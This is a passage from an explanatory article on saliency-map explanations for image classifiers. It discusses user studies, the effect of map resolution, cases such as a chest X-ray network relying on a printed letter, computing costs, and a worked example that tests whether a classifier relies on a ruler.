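| Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 1.0 |

People shown the graphs scored significantly better than people shown either kind of saliency map. The I-GOS and Grad-CAM groups scored almost the same, and neither did much better than guessing. If each group had 20 people, the 0.1-question difference between them has a margin of error of about ±0.7 questions. The study is therefore no evidence that either map helped more, but a modest difference is still possible. It is also weak evidence about resolution, because I-GOS can run at many grid sizes and Shitole and colleagues' description of the study doesn't give the size they used.

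The graphs' success shows that people can make good predictions from a coarse grid. All the patches came from a 7×7 grid, the same size as a Grad-CAM map on a ResNet. The graphs helped by showing how the network responded to combinations of patches, which a single map leaves out. For example, a map might highlight a bird's head and wing equally without showing whether the network needs both or would recognise the bird from either.

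The task also suited the graphs, because students had to judge how the network would respond to partly hidden images, and the graphs showed its confidence on other such images. Students could also click on one of the two choices to highlight the related parts of the graph. With 40 more participants, Shitole and colleagues tested one version without the clicking and another without the graph structure, and both did significantly worse than the full version. The version without clicking still beat Grad-CAM and I-GOS, so clicking doesn't explain the whole advantage.

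Students took longer to read the graphs, but with them they were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With Grad-CAM or I-GOS, their confidence was almost the same in both cases, so it would have given them little warning that they had misunderstood the network.

### Maps that overshoot an object and maps that fall short

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how people judge whether a map matches an object. They made Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet photographs and divided the maps into three groups. Overshooting maps covered at least 75% of the object, but no more than 25% of the highlighted area lay on it. Maps that fell short covered no more than 25% of the object, but at least 75% of the highlighted area lay on it. The remaining maps covered only part of the object, and only part of their highlighted area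 lay on it.

Ninety people each judged 60 maps. One third saw heatmaps, one third contour lines and one third plain masks, which divide the image into highlighted and unhighlighted areas. Each map came in nine versions with different display settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and participants selected every version that captured the object well.

People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map overshot the object and 2.41 when it fell short. For overshooting maps, the average was 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with plain masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that contours and heatmaps let people discount the weaker parts of a map, while a mask gives every highlighted pixel the same importance. People also accepted fewer overshooting maps when the spread of values was complicated than when it was simpler.

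Every map in the study came from Grad-CAM, so the results don't compare coarse maps with fine ones. People may be more forgiving of coarse maps because these maps tend to overshoot small objects, but this is an inference. Suppose a bird's head covers 20×20 pixels. A 64×64 block that covers the whole head overshoots by the study's definition, because only about 10% of the block lies on the head. A fine mask that marks 100 pixels of the head and nothing else falls short, because it covers only a quarter of the head.

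Even then, the results don't predict whether people would prefer the block or the fine mask. Zhao and colleagues also found that people accepted more versions as the overlap between map and object increased, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This overlap is 0.10 for the block and 0.25 for the fine mask, which would favour the fine mask.

People also judged the maps against the object rather than the network, so those following the study's instructions might reject a faithful map of a network that used only the bird's beak.

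### Preference and understanding

People may choose a detailed map because its outline makes sense to them. In pilot studies for *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), most participants preferred maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to maps from LIME. LRP passes the class score back through the network to the pixels, and its maps follow the contours of objects. LIME highlights superpixels, patches of similar-looking neighbouring pixels.

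In the main study, which used only LRP, 64 people predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a photograph, after looking at 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them. People who also saw LRP maps of the 12 examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps also helped people notice particular features that the network responded to, but Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps were of very limited help in predicting its output on new images. The main study had no LIME group, so there is no way to tell whether the preferred map was also the more useful one.

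*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) measured both preference and performance. The method divides an image into connected shapes that are brighter or darker than their surroundings, then estimates how much each shape contributes to the class score, on average, when it joins different combinations of the other shapes. The resulting map has sharp outlines that follow the photograph.

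Forty-three people compared these maps with Grad-CAM and two other methods, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, which also score regions of the image. In the first task, they saw a heatmap and the highest-ranked part of the image, then identified the object by choosing one of four classes or "not sure". Every method revealed the same amount of the image. In the second task, they saw the full image, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation.

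| Method | Correct object | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |

With PartitionSHAP, people answered correctly 81.6% of the time. They chose MorphoSHAP four times as often as Grad-CAM, but identified the object about equally well with both. Accuracy was two points higher with Grad-CAM, but with 976 trials spread over four methods, that difference is too small to show that Grad-CAM was better.

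Success at the first task also doesn't show that people understand the network, because a person can recognise a dog from its face even if the network relied on the grass. The experiment by Colin and colleagues is better evidence on understanding because people had to predict the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The preference for MorphoSHAP may also come from how it divides the image or how sharp its outlines are, so it doesn't show that people prefer finer resolution.

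### Testing resolution alone

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the resolution of a map and measured how well people understood the network. Some recent work has done one or the other. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) varied the size of the superpixels within one method. Small superpixels brought out fine details and larger ones gave more compact maps, but the comparison used fidelity scores and appearance, not a measure of people's understanding.

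Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed people maps that varied in noise rather than resolution. They made pixel-gradient maps for networks trained in different ways. Some had learned from images altered to mislead them, and some of these also had a layer that smoothed their feature maps. The 65 participants rated the maps from the smoothed networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. This fits SmoothGrad's success with huskies and wolves, but a rating of trust doesn't show that people could predict the network's output.

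*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) describes an online study in which people marked the relevant parts of seven artworks, then ranked seven maps of each artwork by how well they matched those parts. The methods included Grad-CAM and the finer-grained LayerCAM. The ranking measures agreement with viewers' expectations, and the methods again differ in more than resolution.

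A direct test could average one pixel-level map into 7×7, 14×14 and 28×28 grids. Each group would study maps at one size and then predict the network's output without seeing the maps, as in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. The test would use one network that relies on the background and another that relies on a small mark, like the white square that Birchfield added to photographs of cars. Because averaging also removes noise, another group would see a smoothed map at full resolution. If maps work best when their resolution matches the size of the feature, coarse maps should work best for the first network and fine maps for the second.

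## What can a user see in a finer map, and what does it cost to compute?

A finer map can separate two things that share one cell of a coarse map, such as a printed letter and the shoulder beside it on an X-ray. Optimising a mask on a finer grid takes hardly any longer, because most of the time is spent running the network, and the network's input image is the same size for any grid. Some other methods take longer to produce finer maps.

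### The letter on the chest X-ray

Khorram and colleagues trained a network to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. The images came from COVIDx, a public collection with 13,786 training and 1,572 validation images. They then used iGOS++, their mask optimiser, to find out what the network relied on.

On some X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the 32×32 mask highlighted a printed letter "R", which usually marks the patient's right side. The 8×8 Grad-CAM map highlighted the chest area without any specific location, according to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021). A user would expect a map for a lung disease to highlight the chest, so the coarse map gave no reason for suspicion.

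Khorram and colleagues then edited the images to test what the mask suggested. They started from a heavily blurred X-ray and restored the 6% of pixels that the mask ranked highest, most of them in the area of the letter. In one example, the network predicted COVID-19 with only 43% confidence, but that was still the highest of the three classes. When they instead blurred the highest-ranked 12% of pixels in the original X-rays, the network no longer predicted COVID-19.

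Both edits used the mask's own pixels, which included more than the letter. Khorram and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on the mask. They used a text-detection program to draw boxes around the printed characters, then restored only the contents of those boxes to blurred X-rays. The network had classified all the blurred images as normal. With the text restored, it classified all of them as COVID-19, including X-rays of pneumonia patients. This is strong evidence that the text alone could produce the diagnosis. However, the test covered only a few examples, and the researchers describe the problem as occasional, so it is unclear how many predictions depended on the text.

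Khorram and colleagues then removed the characters from both the training and validation images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. Recall, the share of true cases that the network finds, rose from 91.85% to 94.49%. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, barely changed (95.75% before and 95.70% after). Accuracy rose from 95.19% to 95.93%, or about 12 more correct images out of 1,572. They report the best validation result for each version of the data, so chance may account for part of this small gain, and the text-only test is better evidence that the fault existed.

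The finer grid probably helped to find the letter, but the case doesn't prove it. One cell of an 8×8 grid covers 1.6% of the image, compared with 0.1% for a 32×32 grid, so an 8×8 cell over the letter would probably also contain part of the shoulder or the background. However, the 6% of pixels in the first test cover about as much of the image as four Grad-CAM cells, so even an 8×8 map could have highlighted that area. Grad-CAM highlighted the chest instead, possibly because of the method as well as the grid. Running iGOS++ at 8×8 would have helped to separate the two explanations.

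*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* suggests that high-resolution maps may be crucial for finding faults like this one. In this case, though, a 32×32 mask was enough, because the text detector could outline the characters exactly once the mask had drawn attention to them.

Full resolution is more useful for thin objects. Qi and colleagues find that 28×28 masks usually look better, but they sometimes use 224×224 to capture thin parts, such as an insect's legs. Full resolution might also help with leaf veins, which mattered in one of the experiments with people. Khorram and colleagues found that coarse masks were worse at locating objects when a photograph contained several, such as a group of apples.

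### Seals on floating ice

Small targets are also common in aerial photographs. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay National Park in Alaska. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. They wanted to know whether their detector responded to the seals or to the surrounding ice and rock.

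Zhou and colleagues cut the photographs into 640×640-pixel tiles, which preserved small details that shrinking would have lost. The maps were still coarse, because they applied LayerCAM and a similar method, HiResCAM, to the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 and enlarged the results by bilinear interpolation. They don't give the grid size, but this block normally has one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction, so a 640×640 tile would produce a 20×20 grid. If the software enlarged the tiles first, the grid would be somewhat finer.

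When blacking out parts of the seals stopped a detection, the blacked-out area averaged 0.52% of the image, or about two cells in a 20×20 grid. Maps this coarse can show that the evidence lay on or near a seal, but they only weakly support the further statement by Zhou and colleagues that the highlighted areas followed the animals' contours.

LayerCAM's highest value fell inside the labelled box for 125 of 132 boxes, and HiResCAM's did for 92. LIME, which scores superpixels instead of grid cells, succeeded for 122. LayerCAM and HiResCAM used the same layer, so the gap of 25 percentage points between them comes from how they combine the feature maps, not from resolution. If one feature map adds 3 to the score at a cell and another subtracts 2, LayerCAM gives the cell a 3 and HiResCAM gives it a 1.

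Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the detector needed the seals. A program divided the area in and around each box into superpixels. It altered the superpixel whose change lowered the confidence most, then the next, and stopped when the confidence fell below 0.5 or after a set number of steps.

| Edit | Detections lost | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flat background colour | 97.33% | 0.97 |
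| Random noise | 80.00% | 0.87 |
| Blur | 21.33% | 0.27 |

The detector clearly relied on the seals, though the result depended heavily on what replaced them. A blurred seal may still look like a seal. The test is weaker evidence about the maps, because the program chose its superpixels from the detection boxes, not from the areas the maps highlighted.

The maps also let users examine false detections. In one, with a confidence of 0.58, all three methods highlighted a patch of black ice. The box already showed where the mistake was, so the maps mainly helped to rule out other explanations, such as a real seal nearby. As with the foxes, they couldn't show which feature of the ice caused the error. Zhou and colleagues suggest training with more examples of black ice without seals, which seems sensible because they had removed photographs without seals from the training data.

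Another error was a single box around two adjacent seals. A finer mask might have shown whether the evidence for that box came from one animal or both.

### Where the computing time goes

Qi and colleagues timed several methods on 5,000 images, using a ResNet50 and one graphics card. Their figures, in seconds per image, date from 2020 and would be lower on current hardware.

| Method | 7×7 | 28×28 | 224×224 |
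|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | under 1 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | under 1 |
| I-GOS | 5.62 | 5.70 | 6.07 |
| 2017 mask | 14.24 | 14.66 | 17.03 |
| RISE | – | – | 61.77 |

A 224×224 mask has 1,024 times as many values as a 7×7 mask, but I-GOS took only 8% longer to compute it. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 mask method took 20% longer.

This is because both methods enlarge the mask to image size before each run of the network. I-GOS needed 13 rounds on average, each with 20 passes for the integrated gradient and more for the step size, so a mask requires at least 260 passes at any resolution. A finer grid adds only the work of updating and smoothing more mask values, which is small by comparison. Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. RISE was slow because it ran the network on 8,000 masked copies of each image.

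The quality of the code can affect running time more than the grid size does. In 2021 Khorram and colleagues timed an improved version of I-GOS on the same model of graphics card. It took 1.50 seconds at 28×28 and 1.48 at 224×224. The new code saved over four seconds, whereas going from the finest to the coarsest grid had saved less than half a second. Their own iGOS++ took 16.67 seconds at 28×28 and 12.25 at 224×224, and they attribute its slowness to the way it chooses the step size. The number of step sizes it has to try may differ between grids, which could explain why the finer mask was faster.

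The same reasoning applies to vision-language models, although each pass through one takes more computation. Xing and colleagues reported in 2025 that their adaptation of iGOS++ averaged 7.4 seconds per question with one mask and 19.1 seconds with separate deletion and insertion masks. The model's answer is already known, so the program can compute the probability of every word in that answer in a single pass, without generating the answer again for each mask.

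### When finer detail does take longer

Some methods get finer detail by running the network more often or on larger images. CAMERAS does both by combining maps from enlarged copies of the image. Jalwana and colleagues timed CAMERAS in 2021, and Cooper and colleagues timed their coarse-to-fine search, HiPe, on a different graphics card. Extremal perturbation, a later kind of optimised mask, fixes in advance how much of the image the mask may cover. The times are again in seconds per image.

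| Method | Jalwana and colleagues | Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| CAMERAS | 0.44 | – |
| HiPe | – | 0.94 |
| RISE | 26.4 | 25.87 |
| Extremal perturbation | 35.8 | 53.4 |

CAMERAS took about six times as long as Grad-CAM, but it still took less than half a second. Its largest copy of the image has about 20 times as many pixels as the original, so the increase could have been much greater. The graphics card probably had spare capacity when it processed one small image at a time.

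HiPe's time varies from image to image, because it tests small blocks only where large ones mattered.

The cost rises fastest in methods that rank regions by a greedy search. To choose the first region, the program tests all *n* of them. It then tests the remaining *n* − 1 together with the first choice, and so on, which gives a total of

$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tests. A 7×7 grid needs 1,225 tests, a 14×14 grid 19,306 and a 28×28 grid 307,720. RISE took about 8 milliseconds per masked image in the timings from 2020. At that rate, the 7×7 search would take about 10 seconds and the 28×28 search about 40 minutes.

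*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this growth. At the start of each phase, it tests every remaining region once and accepts the best. It then sets aside regions that did much worse and compares only a small group of promising ones before the next phase begins. With fixed settings, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of regions, so going from 7×7 to 28×28 multiplies the tests by about 16 instead of 251. Gu and colleagues report that the rankings are almost as faithful as those from the full greedy search. Unlike in mask optimisation, a finer division of the image still requires more computation.

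Users who need only a small set of important regions can avoid ranking the rest. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* presents TRACE, which draws random masks with a fixed number of regions, keeps the best ones and makes their regions more likely in the next round. The number of masks is set in advance, so smaller regions don't require more tests. But the same number of tests may find a worse mask on a finer grid, because there are 15.6 billion ways to choose four cells from a 28×28 grid, compared with 211,876 for a 7×7 grid.

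The TRACE experiments on ImageNet used 64 superpixels per image, about as many regions as Grad-CAM's 8×8 grid on the X-rays. A single edit based on TRACE's mask also corrected vision-language models' wrong answers about which objects were in a photograph, in 94.44% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, so a short list of regions can be enough to guide a correction.

### A worked inspection

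In an invented example, a classifier gives a 224×224 photograph of a mole a probability of 0.88 for "malignant". A ruler lies beside the mole, and the user wants to know whether the classifier relied on the ruler.

1. **Check that the prediction depends on the image.** Blur the whole photograph and run the classifier again. The probability falls to 0.05. If it had stayed near 0.88, no map could have explained it.
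2. **Compute a coarse map.** Grad-CAM's 7×7 map highlights one cell, which contains the edge of the mole and the end of the ruler.
3. **Choose a grid that separates the two.** They are 12 pixels apart. The cells of a 7×7 grid are 32 pixels wide and those of a 28×28 grid are 8, so 28×28 should be fine enough.
4. **Optimise a mask on that grid.** Search the whole image, even though only one cell is ambiguous. Limiting the search to that cell would save almost no time, and on the X-rays a search limited to the chest would have missed the letter. Here the mask highlights the end of the ruler.
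5. **Draw simple outlines around the ruler and the mole.** Using these shapes instead of the mask's own pixels keeps any adversarial pattern in the mask out of the test.
6. **Remove each object in turn.** Fill the gap with the colour of the surrounding skin, then repeat the test with blur. As a control, remove a patch of plain skin of the same size.
7. **Show each object alone.** Restore it to the blurred photograph and leave everything else blurred.

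Suppose that both kinds of filling give similar results:

| Image | Probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 |
| Ruler removed | 0.31 |
| Mole removed | 0.80 |
| Plain skin removed | 0.87 |
| Only the ruler shown | 0.72 |
| Only the mole shown | 0.20 |
| Everything blurred | 0.05 |

Removing the ruler lowers the probability much more than removing the mole or the plain skin, and the ruler alone restores most of it, so the classifier relied mainly on the ruler for this photograph.

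The two tests can also disagree. If removing the ruler lowered the probability but showing it alone did not restore it, the classifier might depend on the ruler and the mole together, or the edit might have disrupted the image. Filling the removed area differently would help to distinguish these explanations.

If the ruler alone were enough but removing it changed little, the photograph would probably contain other sufficient evidence. The user should then remove the ruler and the mole together, and look for further evidence if the probability stays high. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* found that about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs had more than one set of patches sufficient for a confident prediction, even when the sets could share no more than one patch out of 49.

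One photograph can't show how often the classifier makes this mistake. To find out, the user could remove the rulers from many photographs and add rulers to photographs of harmless moles. These tests need no more maps, and each edited photograph takes only one pass through the network. If the predictions regularly change, the next step is to remove the rulers from the training images and retrain the classifier, as Khorram and colleagues did with the letters.
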